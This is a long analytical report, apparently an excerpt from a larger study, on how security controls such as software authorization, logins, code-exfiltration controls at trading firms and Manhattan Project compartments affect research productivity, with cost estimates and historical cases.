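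Even a careful audit could not always separate delays caused by security software from those caused by weak computers, because the software takes longer to run on a weak computer. If it added one minute to the login on a new machine and 20 minutes on an old one, the same control would seem a minor delay in one office and a serious one in another. The cheapest remedy would then be to buy new computers and keep the security software. The department could measure the effect by timing logins on old and new machines, with and without the scanning software.

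The department set up an office to manage the user experience in response to both the letter and the Board's study, according to DefenseScoop's *The computers are getting fixed*. It is hard to establish whether users now lose less time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 24 of the department's IT business programs in its *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025). It found that the department had not reported required performance measures, such as customer satisfaction, for all of them. Those programs run business functions, not engineers' workstations, but the gap suggests that the department still doesn't routinely measure how its systems affect the people who use them.

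### What repeated logins do to a working day

In *The Great Authentication Fatigue*, Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014) asked 23 US government employees to record every login and other identity check for 24 hours. All were knowledge workers, and at least 16 were researchers. They worked at NIST, which writes the security standard for defense contractors.

The participants recorded 528 events, an average of 23 each, with individual totals ranging from 4 to 40. Something went wrong in 48 cases, or 9.1 percent, most often because someone mistyped a password. In the full report, *Authentication Diary Study*, Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014) suspected that the true number of events was higher because many participants didn't record logins outside work.

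The diaries don't measure lost output, which depends heavily on how long people take to recover their concentration. If each of 23 logins takes ten seconds, the total is under four minutes, or less than 1 percent of an eight-hour day. If each one also costs a minute of lost thought, the total rises to about 27 minutes, or nearly 6 percent. The ten-second and one-minute figures are both assumptions. One participant said in an interview that they had gone to fetch a login token from a bag, met a colleague in the hallway and come back less clear about the message they had meant to write.

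Several participants also overestimated how often they logged in. Clifford Nass, an expert on multitasking at Stanford University, told Sasse and colleagues he suspected that people notice the mental effort of logging in because they have no choice about it. These overestimates are a reason to distrust surveys that ask staff how many hours they lose to security, although a task can irritate people enough to change their behavior even when it takes little time.

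Several participants changed how they worked. Computers at the agency locked after 15 minutes without activity, so some people kept moving the mouse. Others saved up tasks that needed the same system and did them together, which reduced logins but delayed replies. Some refused a work laptop because it required two logins to start, so when they traveled, colleagues who needed an answer from them could wait several days. Participants also said they had dropped innovative ideas because pursuing them would involve "the battle with security".

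Abandoning those ideas may have been a greater loss than all the time spent typing, but the study couldn't measure that loss. The participants were volunteers, and a one-day diary can't show whether an unusual deadline affected the results. Organizations have since adopted more single sign-on, in which one login opens several systems. Steves and colleagues recommended this, along with password managers and consistent password rules. Single sign-on should reduce interruptions without giving anyone access to more data.

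### The compliance budget

Employees tolerate only so much inconvenience from security rules. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 people at two large commercial organizations about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The decision depended largely on the burdens and benefits to the individual employee. The paper describes each person's willingness to put effort into security as a budget, which every password change, approval form and locked screen reduces. Once it runs out, people start to work around the rules, and they may break an important rule that takes little effort to follow because a tedious one has already exhausted their patience.

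A larger set of interviews shows what the workarounds look like. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analyzed conversations with 118 employees of a multinational company. All of them understood that they handled sensitive information, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many nevertheless found the official rules unworkable:

| What employees described | Number, of 118 |
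|---|---|
| Security mechanisms blocked their main task | 53 |
| Following the rule slowed their work | 47 |
| They used practices outside the rules to get around a block | 43 |
| Slow IT support led them to find their own solution | 38 |
| They wrote down passwords for systems they seldom used | 37 |
| Colleagues shared accounts because access took too long to set up | 13 |

One employee described a new colleague who waited about four months for access to the team's systems, used other people's logins in the meantime, and was due to leave shortly after his access came through. Another employee had learned to ask senders to change a file's extension so that it would get past the company's filter. A third carried two laptops, one locked down for everyday work and one on which he could install technical software.

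The company recruited participants through its newsletter and paid them about $40. People with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer, but the interviewers didn't ask about rule-breaking directly, so some participants probably left out their workarounds. The counts show that these problems were widespread among the people interviewed, but they don't measure how many hours the company lost.

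The interviews also don't prove that people have a single budget for all rules, since employees may judge each rule separately and ignore the ones that seem pointless. To find out, an employer would have to make one rule more demanding and see whether staff became less careful about an unrelated one. Both explanations support removing demanding rules that protect little. If the budget is shared, removing them would also improve compliance with the remaining rules.

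Workarounds make it harder to estimate how much security reduces productivity. An office where everybody shares passwords may lose little time to the rule against it, because nobody follows the rule. If managers then enforce it, output can fall sharply without any change to the written rule. Cleared defense staff probably take fewer of these shortcuts than office workers at a commercial company, because a serious violation can lead to the loss of their clearance and therefore their job, so they are likely to lose more time waiting.

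### Faster routes to approval

Most attempts to speed up software approval aim to avoid repeating earlier work. One way is to approve an entire environment and let many programs run inside it. The Air Force has built software units for this purpose, including Kessel Run and Platform One. Kessel Run develops applications for air operations, while Platform One supplies shared tools and keeps a store of security-checked software components. An engineer who builds from these components has less to justify than one who starts with an unfamiliar package.

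At US Transportation Command, which moves military people and equipment, programs on a shared platform inherit about 80 percent of their security measures from it, Porchia and Finkenstadt report. Suppose that the platform and each program would need 300 measures if approved separately. Ten independent programs would require 3,000 measures. With inheritance, the command would document 300 for the platform and 60 for each program, or 900 in total. A single program would require 360 measures on the shared platform instead of 300 on its own, so sharing reduces the work only when more than one program uses the platform.

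Under continuous authorization, officials approve the way a team builds and releases software instead of reviewing each new version. Automated tools check the code for weaknesses as programmers submit it, and releases that meet the agreed criteria can go out without a new application. Officials watch current risks on a dashboard. The team must first get its process approved, and it needs money and skilled staff to build the automated checks. This approach suits a group that updates the same program every week better than a scientist who needs one unusual package for a single experiment.

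The Air Force also created a fast-track authorization, in which developers, cybersecurity experts and assessors work together intensively on one system. They spend less time on documents and more on realistic tests. Porchia and Finkenstadt cite approvals in as little as five weeks. Comparing that best case with the usual 6 to 18 months exaggerates the improvement. Teams may also choose the fast track for systems that would have been easier to approve anyway.

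A civilian example compares approval times within one organization. 18F, then a technology team within the GSA, organized similar short sprints for its own division's systems. *Taking the ATO process from 6 months to 30 days* (2018) reports that approvals had taken more than six months each, and that the new process cut them to less than a month and cleared the backlog. The team was describing its own success, and it worked on civilian systems, but such a large drop suggests that most of the original six months was not necessary security work.

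Another remedy is reciprocity, in which one part of the government accepts an approval already granted by another. In 2023 the GAO found that the Defense Department had only partly carried out a recommendation to establish reciprocity, according to Porchia and Finkenstadt. Defense One reports that Congress has since made it the presumption. But in the survey the article describes, even organizations that said they used reciprocity reported no approvals in under six months. Officials who accept another office's judgment are still responsible if the system fails, so cautious ones have a reason to repeat the review.

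In April 2025 the department announced another fast-track process, which would use AI tools to shorten reviews, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Katie Arrington, then the acting chief information officer, said in May that implementation would begin in June. That June, Hunt (2025) argued in *The Pentagon's software approval process is broken. Here's how to fix it* that the approval process rests on sound principles but still leaves troops waiting months or years for software they need.

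There is little independent evidence that any of these routes speeds up delivery. Raley, who contributed to the playbook on continuous authorization, told FedTech that a shared Marine Corps platform had delivered software "orders of magnitude faster" than before, but he was speaking about a system he promotes. Porchia and Finkenstadt suggest that future research compare the approval times, compliance and resource use of the traditional, fast-track and continuous routes. Such a comparison would also need to match systems by difficulty and record later security failures, since an office can approve software faster by checking less of it.

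Porchia and Finkenstadt also identify an unsolved problem with machine-learning systems. Developers may retrain a model often, but a major change to an approved system can require a new authorization. They propose research into approving partial updates, so that a team could improve a model without sending the whole system through review again.

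## Controls on code and data at trading firms

Quantitative trading firms approve their own software without waiting for a government office. Most of their researchers' work also stays inside the company from the first idea to the live trade, so the firms can concentrate on preventing code and data from leaving. The fullest descriptions of their controls come from criminal cases about code that employees took from Goldman Sachs, Société Générale and Citadel between 2009 and 2011. Outsiders learn about later practice mostly from job advertisements and engineering blogs, which firms write to attract recruits. None of these sources measures how much the controls slow research.

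### What the firms protect

A trading firm's most sensitive secrets are the formulas it uses to predict prices, called signals or, often among traders, "alphas". Citadel, a large financial firm in Chicago, used alphas to turn market data into predictions, and its software then placed orders automatically, according to *Government's Sentencing Memorandum Concerning Defendant Yihao Pu* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois, 2015).

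A valuable signal can take very few words to describe. Forbes Ukraine's *Як Headlands Technologies та Річард Хо борються за квантовий алгоритм для торгів*, a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg article, gives a hypothetical example from Headlands Technologies, another high-speed trading firm. An alpha might be that futures on metals beginning with P tend to fall at 2:30 on Tuesday afternoons and rise again at 2:32. The firm would sell platinum and palladium at 2:29 and buy them back at 2:31.

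Anyone could memorize that rule, and a rival who learned it could make it unprofitable. Suppose the price falls by 2 cents and each trade costs the firm 1.5 cents, so the firm earns half a cent. The rival sells slightly earlier, which pushes the price down before the firm can act. If the firm now captures only 1.5 cents of the fall, it earns nothing, even though it still captures three quarters of the predicted move. An employee can also trade on such knowledge directly. Perera (2026), in *Trading Firm Says Ex-Worker Stole Prediction Market Strategy*, reported a lawsuit in which the trading firm DRW Holdings alleged that a worker had used key parts of its strategy to trade against it while still employed there.

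Signals make money only if a firm can act on them quickly. In *People v. Aleynikov*, Judge Fahey of New York's highest court described the other parts of Goldman's high-frequency trading system. Connectivity code exchanged data with the stock exchanges, and infrastructure code kept the system running through the day. A firm whose code reaches a rival can still use its own copy, but it loses some of its lead. One Goldman witness said that a start-up's programmer who had the code would have "the answer in the back of the book". Another had spent 18 months to two years on a component that organized exchange orders into a picture of the market. Another firm could have adopted this component easily because it did not depend on other Goldman code.

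Firms and courts have valued trading code in very different ways. The table includes figures for Société Générale from *United States v. Agrawal* (Raggi, 2013), a federal appeals decision.

| Code | Amount | What the amount measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman's trading system | About $500 million | What Goldman paid in 1999 for the company that built the original version | Fahey |
| Société Générale's two systems | Several million dollars | Development cost; trades using them brought in over $10 million a year | Raggi |
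| Trade secrets taken from Citadel | $10.1 million | A manager's estimate of research and development cost | U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois |
| Headlands' source code | Over $1 billion | The firm's investment, in a dispute with a former employee who denied theft | Forbes Ukraine |

A rival can be willing to pay far more for a firm's code than it cost to develop. The employee in the Citadel case also took strategy and infrastructure code from an unnamed New Jersey firm, "Company A", which estimated that it had spent $2.1 million developing that code. In 2010 Company A sold the infrastructure code alone for $6 million in cash and $10 million in scheduled payments, plus $500,000 a year to manage the software.

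There is much less evidence that a leak has destroyed a strategy. The prosecutors acknowledged that neither Citadel nor Company A had lost money. The employee traded on the data himself and lost $40,000, according to Justia's *United States v. Pu* (2016), a summary of his appeal. He traded from his apartment, so his loss doesn't show what a well-equipped rival could have earned.

### Controls on computers and networks

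Programmers at Goldman copied code from a central repository, changed and tested it, then merged it with their colleagues' work to produce the software that ran each day. No step required code to leave the firm's network, and Goldman forbade employees to take it out. Programmers could therefore do their daily work without anything like the weapons laboratories' review of outbound files.

The earlier formula shows how much this helps. If 1 percent of a researcher's work involves sending something outside, and the controls make that part take five times as long, output falls by only about 4 percent. These inputs are invented, and the loss would be larger for someone who collaborates with a university or often needs outside software.

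**Removable media.** Citadel disabled the USB ports on work computers and told new employees that it prohibited external storage devices. Société Générale prevented computers with access to its trading code from copying the code to disks. Researchers who share an internal network seldom need a portable drive to exchange files, so this control should not hinder their work much.

**Internet and email.** Goldman generally blocked websites where employees could upload code, and it didn't let programmers email source code to themselves. This kind of blocklist leaves most of the web available, but the firm has to keep finding new sites to block. An allowlist would miss fewer upload sites, but employees would have to request each new site they needed.

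Goldman's programmers could work from home by connecting to their office computers. They could see the screen and operate the machine, but the files stayed inside the firm. This let them keep their usual tools, though a poor connection would slow them down.

**Monitoring.** Citadel watched its network for suspicious file transfers, and Goldman kept records of employees' computer activity on its network. Monitoring does not delay researchers until it produces an alert. In *IP Protection in Financial Services*, Warren (2015), who worked for a company that sells repository software, recommends looking for combinations of unusual behavior, such as strange working hours together with very large downloads.

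Some arithmetic supports Warren's advice. Suppose a firm has 1,000 programmers, and each of those two signs appears on 1 percent of their working days. Either sign alone would produce ten alerts a day, nearly all about innocent people. If the signs were independent, requiring both would produce an average of one alert every ten days. The signs are probably correlated, though, because a programmer with a deadline may work late and download a lot of code. Busy research teams could therefore trigger many false alerts.

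Court records may make all these controls look stronger than they were. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, which gives firms and prosecutors a reason to list every precaution. The records also leave out the details that matter most for productivity, such as how often Citadel granted exceptions to its ban on storage devices and how long researchers waited for them.

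### Three cases of stolen code

Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer earning $400,000 a year at Goldman, accepted a $1.2 million job at Teza Technologies, a start-up that had no trading software yet. On his last day in June 2009, he transferred more than 17 megabytes of source code to an outside server. Goldman's web filter did not cover the site, and its security staff discovered the transfer later that month. A limit on transfer speed would have offered little protection because the transfer was so small.

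The courts took almost nine years to settle whether Sergey Aleynikov had committed a crime by copying Goldman Sachs's code. A federal jury convicted him in 2010, but an appeals court reversed the verdict in 2012. It held that the code was not a physical good, as one federal law required, and that Goldman had not intended it for use in commerce, as the other required. New York prosecutors then charged him under state law. A jury found him guilty on one count in 2015, the trial judge set the verdict aside, and a higher court restored it in 2017. New York's highest court unanimously upheld the conviction in 2018 (Russell and Neuner, 2018, *Court Applies Pre-Digital Age Law to Digital Age Technology*). Judge Eugene Fahey reasoned that code copied to a hard drive takes up physical space there.

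At Société Générale in New York, an internal restriction on access to code failed because of a colleague's mistake. Samarth Agrawal joined the bank as an analyst who developed indicators for one of its trading systems, and analysts had no access to the system's code. The bank promoted him to trader in April 2009. Two months later a programmer, on a supervisor's instructions, gave him the code for that system and accidentally included the code for three others. Agrawal took home physical copies of code from two systems, which the bank's block on disks did not prevent.

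Agrawal planned to build similar systems for Tower Research Capital, a New York hedge fund that had offered him more than $500,000 in salary and bonuses, plus a share of the profits. FBI agents arrested him on the day he was to start work there. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2013. Raggi distinguished the case from Aleynikov's federal case partly because the prosecutors had identified the product in commerce as the securities the bank traded, not its secret software.

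Citadel's controls were stricter on paper but took longer to expose a theft. Yihao Pu, an engineer who worked on its trading strategies, began bypassing the firm's restrictions in November 2010 and copied thousands of files. Citadel confronted him about nine months later, after noticing that his computer was using a suspicious amount of network capacity. He pleaded guilty to trade-secret charges involving both Citadel and Company A, and the district court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court vacated the sentence, holding that the district court's findings did not support an intended loss of about $12 million, Justia reports.

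The appeals court also rejected the restitution award because the evidence lacked a complete accounting of the investigation's cost. Citadel had sought $759,649.55 for outside lawyers and computer specialists over less than four weeks, or nearly $30,000 a day. That amount still gives a rough idea of what an incident costs, though it excludes the time of Citadel's own staff and any research they had to postpone.

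By the time of Agrawal's arrest, former employees of UBS, Goldman and Citadel had all faced similar accusations within 18 months, according to WatersTechnology's *Secrets and Lies*. Such disputes have continued. Simson (2026), in *Citadel Securities Drops Portofino Suit To Chase UK Judgment*, reported that in July 2026 Citadel Securities agreed to drop a New York lawsuit against a cryptocurrency firm founded by two former employees, so that it could enforce a judgment of about £6 million it had already won in Britain. In December a Manhattan jury quickly acquitted a California trader of stealing a former employer's code, according to Brush (2026), in *Quant Trader Acquitted Of Stealing Lucrative Trade Secrets*.

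*Investment Firm Says Analyst Used AI To Steal Source Code* (Steele, 2026) describes a newer lawsuit, which alleges that an analyst at the quantitative arm of the investment firm Point72 used company-provided AI programs to extract source code for a competitor. Firms provide these tools to make researchers faster. If such a case is proven, other firms may restrict their AI tools, which would probably slow researchers far more than disabling USB ports does.

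Court cases mainly reveal failures. A blocked port that discourages someone from copying code leaves no court record, so these cases can't show how often the controls work.

### Contracts and paid leave

Technical controls can't remove what a departing researcher remembers. Agrawal gave Tower's staff detailed handwritten descriptions of the system he wanted them to build. Firms try to prevent this kind of leak through contracts. Société Générale periodically required employees to promise to return all documents and never to disclose confidential information, even after leaving the firm. Goldman's employees acknowledged that the software they wrote belonged to the firm.

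Société Générale also kept departing staff away from competitors for a time. When Agrawal resigned in November 2009, he began several months of paid leave, during which the bank gave him little work and he could not work for a competitor. He was due to join Tower in April 2010.

Paid leave can protect a secret because trading signals lose value as markets change and rivals make their own discoveries. A signal that lost 10 percent of its remaining value each month would retain 59 percent after five months and 28 percent after a year. Paid leave would do less to protect a general method that stays useful for years. It also works only if the employee obeys the terms, and Agrawal continued to meet Tower's staff throughout his leave.

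This control takes no time from the people still doing research. It burdens the firm that pays the absent employee, the firm that waits for a recruit and the researcher whose skills go unused. In a hypothetical case where every researcher moved to a competitor after five years and spent six months on leave in between, the industry would lose about 9 percent of their time. Société Générale's terms from 2009 don't show what other firms require today.

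### Open inside, guarded outside

A firm can restrict what leaves its network and still give staff wide access inside it. In WatersTechnology's *Preventing Internal Breaches*, Steve Schoener, an executive at the technology company Eze Castle, said that hedge funds are very secretive toward outsiders but "quick to give everybody access to everything" internally. The article calls this backward because most breaches at hedge funds come from within. Schoener probably saw many funds through his work, but companies like his benefit when customers spend more on technology.

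Renaissance Technologies, one of the most successful hedge funds, reportedly has its researchers share a code base, but accounts of the firm rely largely on the recollections of former staff. Lifelong promises of confidentiality, like those at Société Générale, discourage most people from describing their old firm in detail, so the few who do may not be typical. The evidence about Goldman is firmer because employees testified under oath. Aleynikov worked mainly on infrastructure and one exchange connection, but he had access to all the source code of the high-frequency trading system.

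G-Research, a quantitative research firm in London, is more restrictive. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer*, for the team that protects its intellectual property, lists encrypted hosting for source code and documents, approval procedures for access, and tools that scan for and classify sensitive material. Some work on its physical servers requires two people. A job-board copy of another G-Research advertisement mentions data-loss prevention, email security and controls on privileged accounts.

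| Firm | Limits on what leaves | Access inside |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2009 | No code off the network; filtered web | A programmer who worked on a few components could read the whole trading system's code |
| Société Générale, 2009 | No copying of trading code to disks | Analysts could not read the trading code |
| Citadel, 2010–2011 | Disabled ports; monitored transfers | Some limits within the network, with few details public |
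| G-Research, recent | Scanning tools; email security | Approval procedures and encrypted repositories |

G-Research is more generous with computing power. An intern quoted in the advertisement was surprised that he could run about as many jobs on its computing cluster as a full-time researcher. The firm chose the quotation for recruitment, so his experience may not be typical, but it shows that a firm can restrict access to its secrets without rationing the computing power used for research.

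Whether internal restrictions are worthwhile depends on how much researchers gain from seeing each other's work. Suppose a group has 50 researchers, each with a 0.2 percent chance per year of taking everything they can access, and a leak of all the code would cost $100 million. With open access, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If each researcher can access only a tenth of the code, the expected loss falls to $1 million. If the group earns $200 million a year, the restrictions are worthwhile only if they reduce earnings by less than $9 million, or 4.5 percent.

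The example assumes that a leak of a tenth of the code does a tenth as much damage as a leak of all of it. That may be reasonable for a firm that trades on many independent signals, but not for one whose profits depend on a single idea. A firm would also need to know how much its researchers learn from each other's code, which is much harder to estimate than the time they spend waiting for access.

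### In-house computing, support and pay

Trading firms build some of their private computing systems for speed, and these systems also make a closed environment easier to work in. In *Navigating Infrastructure as Code (IaC) in a non-cloud trading environment*, Nicolás explains why Optiver, a trading firm founded in Amsterdam, runs its own networks and servers. Microseconds can decide whether a trade makes money, so the firm installs equipment in data centers close to dozens of exchanges instead of renting computers from a cloud provider. It would need most of this equipment even if it had no secrets, so the expense should not count as a cost of security.

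Optiver also automates much of the work of setting up a new site. Engineers write a short description of what they need, and software turns it into a detailed plan that covers every cable and server. Technicians connect the equipment, and automated tools check the connections and configure the machines. Later audits compare the equipment with the plan and flag any difference for a person to investigate. Security staff could use the same audits to find unauthorized devices, although Nicolás presents them as a way to manage equipment.

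G-Research has its own data centers too, and its developers work "side-by-side" with researchers, according to its recruitment page *Quantitative Developer*. Another advertisement lists recent projects, including a faster simulation engine and support for training machine-learning models across many computers. G-Research also expects its security engineers to work with researchers and avoid "unnecessary friction". These pages don't give waiting times for software approval, so they can't show whether G-Research is faster than a defense contractor.

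G-Research is security-conscious but shares some code publicly. Its *Open Source Software* page describes its work on public data-science and machine-learning tools. If the firm kept every improvement private, its engineers would have to reapply them each time the public version was updated.

High pay may persuade people to accept these restrictions. Pu's first job after college, at Company A, paid a $100,000 salary and a $47,000 bonus. Citadel then offered him $110,000 and two bonuses of $20,000 each. But rivals also use high pay to attract staff. Teza offered Aleynikov three times what he earned at Goldman. A salary doesn't show how much of it compensates for the restrictions and how much reflects competition for skilled people.

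Profit per employee is no better a measure of what security costs. Suppose a group of 50 people earns $100 million, or $2 million each. The next year it trades with twice as much money and would earn $150 million, but new controls reduce that by 10 percent. Profit per employee rises to $2.7 million, even though the controls cost the group $15 million. A volatile market or a decision to outsource support staff could also raise the figure without any change in research productivity.

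A method from the Citadel case could provide a better measure. The manager of the trading group estimated what the stolen trade secrets had cost to develop from the number of employees who worked on them, their pay and the time they spent. A firm could estimate the cost of each new signal in the same way and compare teams with and without a new control. Firms that can reconstruct these costs for a court could probably track them routinely, but they have little reason to publish results that would help rivals judge their research.

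## Compartments and clearances

Trading firms mostly guard the edge of their networks, and former staff of Renaissance Technologies say its researchers share a single code base. Secret government programs guard that edge and also divide their own staff into compartments.

The best-known evidence on the burden of compartments and clearances is testimony from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. In 1994, a government commission collected estimates of security spending. The most careful measurement comes from a study of inventions that the government ordered kept secret during the Second World War.

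### What a compartment protects and what it blocks

A compartment limits the damage when someone spies or loses a document. Suppose managers divide a program of 100 people into five compartments of 20. A spy in one compartment can learn roughly a fifth of the secrets instead of all of them. After a leak, investigators have 20 people to question instead of 100.

The division also rules out most conversations. A group of 100 contains 4,950 possible pairs of colleagues, and with five equal compartments only 950 of those pairs, or 19 percent, may talk freely about their work. An idea that needs facts from three people is even harder to reach, because only about 3.5 percent of possible groups of three fall inside one compartment. A good manager can preserve more of the useful conversations by grouping people who obviously need each other, but in research nobody knows in advance which facts belong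 together.

Research suffers when compartments keep researchers from talking to each other. Two teams may each solve the same problem. A mistake may go unnoticed because the person who would recognize it can't see the work. Staff also spend time finding out who may be told what, and some will decide not to bother asking.

### General Groves and the Los Alamos fence

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army from 1942, wanted all workers to know what their own jobs required and nothing else. In his memoirs he called this rule the heart of security. He also thought it made the project more efficient, because people kept to their own tasks.

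Groves's case for compartments has some force. Most of the project's workers could build or run part of a factory without knowing it was for a bomb. Scientists left to follow their curiosity could have spent weeks on questions that didn't help build the weapon. Groves also couldn't be sure his investigators had caught every spy, and compartments limited the harm from any they missed.

At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, director J. Robert Oppenheimer insisted on free discussion inside the laboratory and accepted tight controls around it in return. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he had settled the rules by June 1943. Anyone who could work better with a written document could have it. Group leaders could grant access to particular information, and division leaders could open everything to any cleared person. No rule limited conversation, though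 the laboratory urged people to think before they spoke.

The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium on technical progress. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it raised morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the project's sites in Chicago and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, even though Los Alamos needed that information.

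Residents gave up privacy and freedom of movement in exchange for this openness. Military police guarded the gates, censors began reading personal mail in December 1943, and until the fall of 1944 residents could leave the area only in emergencies. Scientists inside were careless with paper, and night patrols confiscated an average of about 30 unsecured documents a week.

At least two scientists inside the fence spied for the Soviet Union, and neither knew about the other. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission, passed on details of weapon design. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at the laboratory, supplied data that added to and confirmed Fuchs's reports.

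Their success partly supports Groves. Open discussion gave each man more to report, and two spies with overlapping knowledge let Moscow check one account against the other. Strict compartments would have reduced that overlap, but they would have done less to limit what Fuchs learned from his own work on the bomb, which he needed to know under any rule. The outer barrier of clearances, censors and guards, which Oppenheimer had offered in exchange for openness, stopped neither man.

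### Szilard's claim that compartments delayed the bomb

Leo Szilard (1944) made the most serious accusation against compartments in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, which set out his complaints for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, the director of the government's wartime research. Szilard, a physicist who had worked on uranium since before the government took an interest, wrote that from the fall of 1940 officials had barred uranium groups from exchanging views freely. At Columbia University, he and Enrico Fermi studied fission, while Harold Urey worked on separating the explosive form of uranium. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant nuclear measurements but didn't realize that a small bomb was possible with the separated material. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects, did realize it, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

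Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartments had delayed the bomb by 18 months, according to Leviero's *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. He said that if the Americans had reached the British conclusion in the fall of 1940, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. His "best guess" for the date was the spring of 1944. He also said that work was duplicated because American scientists could not discuss methods of making plutonium with their Canadian colleagues, who developed a better process by themselves. The committee's chairman suggested that Groves might wish to reply.

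The dates weaken the claim. Less than a year passed between the fall of 1940 and the British message, so the missed idea alone can't account for 18 months. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two of the British scientists Szilard credited, made their key estimate in March 1940, months before the American restrictions began. American physicists had therefore missed the idea while they were still free to talk. The restrictions may have stopped them from catching up, which would be a less serious harm. The restrictions also began about two years before Groves took over, so they are poor evidence about his management.

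Szilard also spent much of his memorandum blaming the shortage of money before 1942, scientists' lack of authority to buy materials, and the Army's choice of an engineering firm, which he thought had delayed the work by four months. His forecasts were not always right. He gave a uranium separation plant at Oak Ridge and the reactors for making plutonium roughly even chances of success, and both worked.

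Szilard's argument still deserves weight because he was not against secrecy. In 1939 he wanted physicists to take precautions with their work on chain reactions, while Fermi opposed censorship. Szilard also admitted that nobody could name the inventions that freer exchange would have produced. The same difficulty affects every estimate of how compartments changed the pace of research, including Groves's belief that they saved time.

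### A hazard that nobody at Oak Ridge could see

Compartments can hide dangers, as they did at Oak Ridge. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk about his wartime work as a young physicist, Richard Feynman described how staff there were learning to purify uranium without knowing how a bomb worked. They kept measuring the material incorrectly. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, asked to visit and help, but the Army at first refused because it wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place.

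When Segrè finally went, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution through the plant. They told him they planned to handle the purified material the same way. Army officials knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and believed the plant would never hold that much at once. They did not know that water slows neutrons, so a far smaller amount in solution can start a deadly chain reaction.

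Oppenheimer sent Feynman to inspect the plant, where he found dangers that Segrè had missed, such as boxes of material stacked on both sides of the same wall. An officer asked him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that people could not follow such rules reliably unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would take no responsibility for the plant otherwise. A colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then began redesigning the plant.

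Feynman told this story long afterward and for laughs, so he may have embellished the details. The hazard still shows a weakness in Groves's rule. Someone has to decide what each person needs to know, and here the officials who decided did not understand the danger. The decision to share the information took five minutes once the right people asked. Most of the delay came earlier, because nobody at Oak Ridge knew they needed to ask.

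Feynman also described visiting the Chicago laboratory, where he went from group to group collecting problems. One researcher explained a problem his group had worked on for three months. Feynman suggested another method, and the researcher solved it in half an hour. An outsider's suggestion rarely works so well, but a laboratory that bars visitors loses the chance of such gains.

### Feynman's computing group

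Feynman's best-known example is the group that used IBM punch-card machines to calculate how the bomb would explode. Many of the operators were young soldiers whom the Army had picked for their engineering ability, and nobody had told them what the numbers meant. When Feynman took charge, Oppenheimer got permission from the security staff for Feynman to explain the work's purpose to them in a lecture. Feynman recalled a "complete transformation", in which the operators worked at night without supervision and invented better methods.

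*The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) is a history of the same group by a laboratory scientist. Patty Templeton, of the laboratory's National Security Research Center, reports how long each calculation took.

| Account | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 problems in 3 months |
| Archer | Fewer than one a month | 12 problems in 4 months |
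| Templeton | 3 months per calculation | Less than 3 weeks per calculation |

Feynman's figures imply a ninefold increase, from one problem every three months to three a month. Archer's count for April to July 1945 also comes to three a month. Elsewhere in the talk, Feynman quoted a colleague who put the output at nearly two a month, which would make the increase about sixfold. The group clearly became much faster, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

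It is harder to say how much of the increase came from the lecture. According to Archer, a major part came from running up to three problems at once, with cards of a different color for each, so that machines no longer stood idle. If three problems could share the machines without slowing each other down, this alone would triple output. The operators seem to have worked out such improvements after they learned the purpose of their work, so the lecture may have contributed to this part of the increase too.

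Other things had changed too. The group began to use faster multiplying machines in November 1944, so Feynman's nine slow months fell mostly before the upgrade. In January 1945 Feynman replaced a manager who had neglected the work because he enjoyed experimenting with the machines. Archer thinks the lecture probably took place in April, after a month in which the group finished nothing. The first bomb test was then only three months away, so everyone had reason to hurry.

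No one can separate these causes now, but the disclosure carried little risk. Archer lists about 20 operators, all of whom already worked behind the fence, so telling them added few people to the thousands who could have betrayed the project. It also gave the operators a way to notice mistakes, because once they knew what the numbers represented, they could tell that a higher pressure meant a more powerful explosion.

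### Lockheed's Skunk Works

The Skunk Works, a small design group at the aircraft maker Lockheed, is the usual example of a secret team that worked fast. Lockheed set it up in 1943 to build a jet fighter, the XP-80, and the group finished the prototype in 143 days. Kelly Johnson, who led the group, later wrote rules for such projects. He wanted to restrict the number of people connected with a project "in an almost vicious manner" and to use 10 to 25 percent of the normal staff. His rules also gave the manager almost complete control, kept required reports to a minimum and strictly controlled outsiders' access.

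This arrangement differs from the compartments that Groves favored. If all 20 members of a team may see the whole project, the barrier around the team doesn't stop them from discussing it with each other. A small team also needs less coordination, so limiting its size to protect the secret may also account for some of its speed. OpenAI has restricted some projects to named staff and could gain in the same way if those teams have the skills they need.

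The Skunk Works record doesn't show that secrecy made the group fast. Johnson chose strong engineers, and his customers accepted fewer reports and let him make decisions quickly. An open team with those advantages might have been as fast or faster. People also remember the successful aircraft better than the canceled ones. The method suits products that a few dozen people can design and is less useful for programs that need thousands of specialists.

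### What special-access security adds to a program's cost

The government refuses to acknowledge that some special access programs exist. The Joint Security Commission's *Understanding Security Costs*, part of a 1994 review for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, gives ranges for direct security spending:

| Type of program | Direct security cost as a share of operating costs |
|---|---|
| Unclassified | 0.5–1 percent |
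| Classified but acknowledged | 1–3 percent |
| Unacknowledged | 3–10 percent |
| One special-access manager's estimate | Up to 40 percent |

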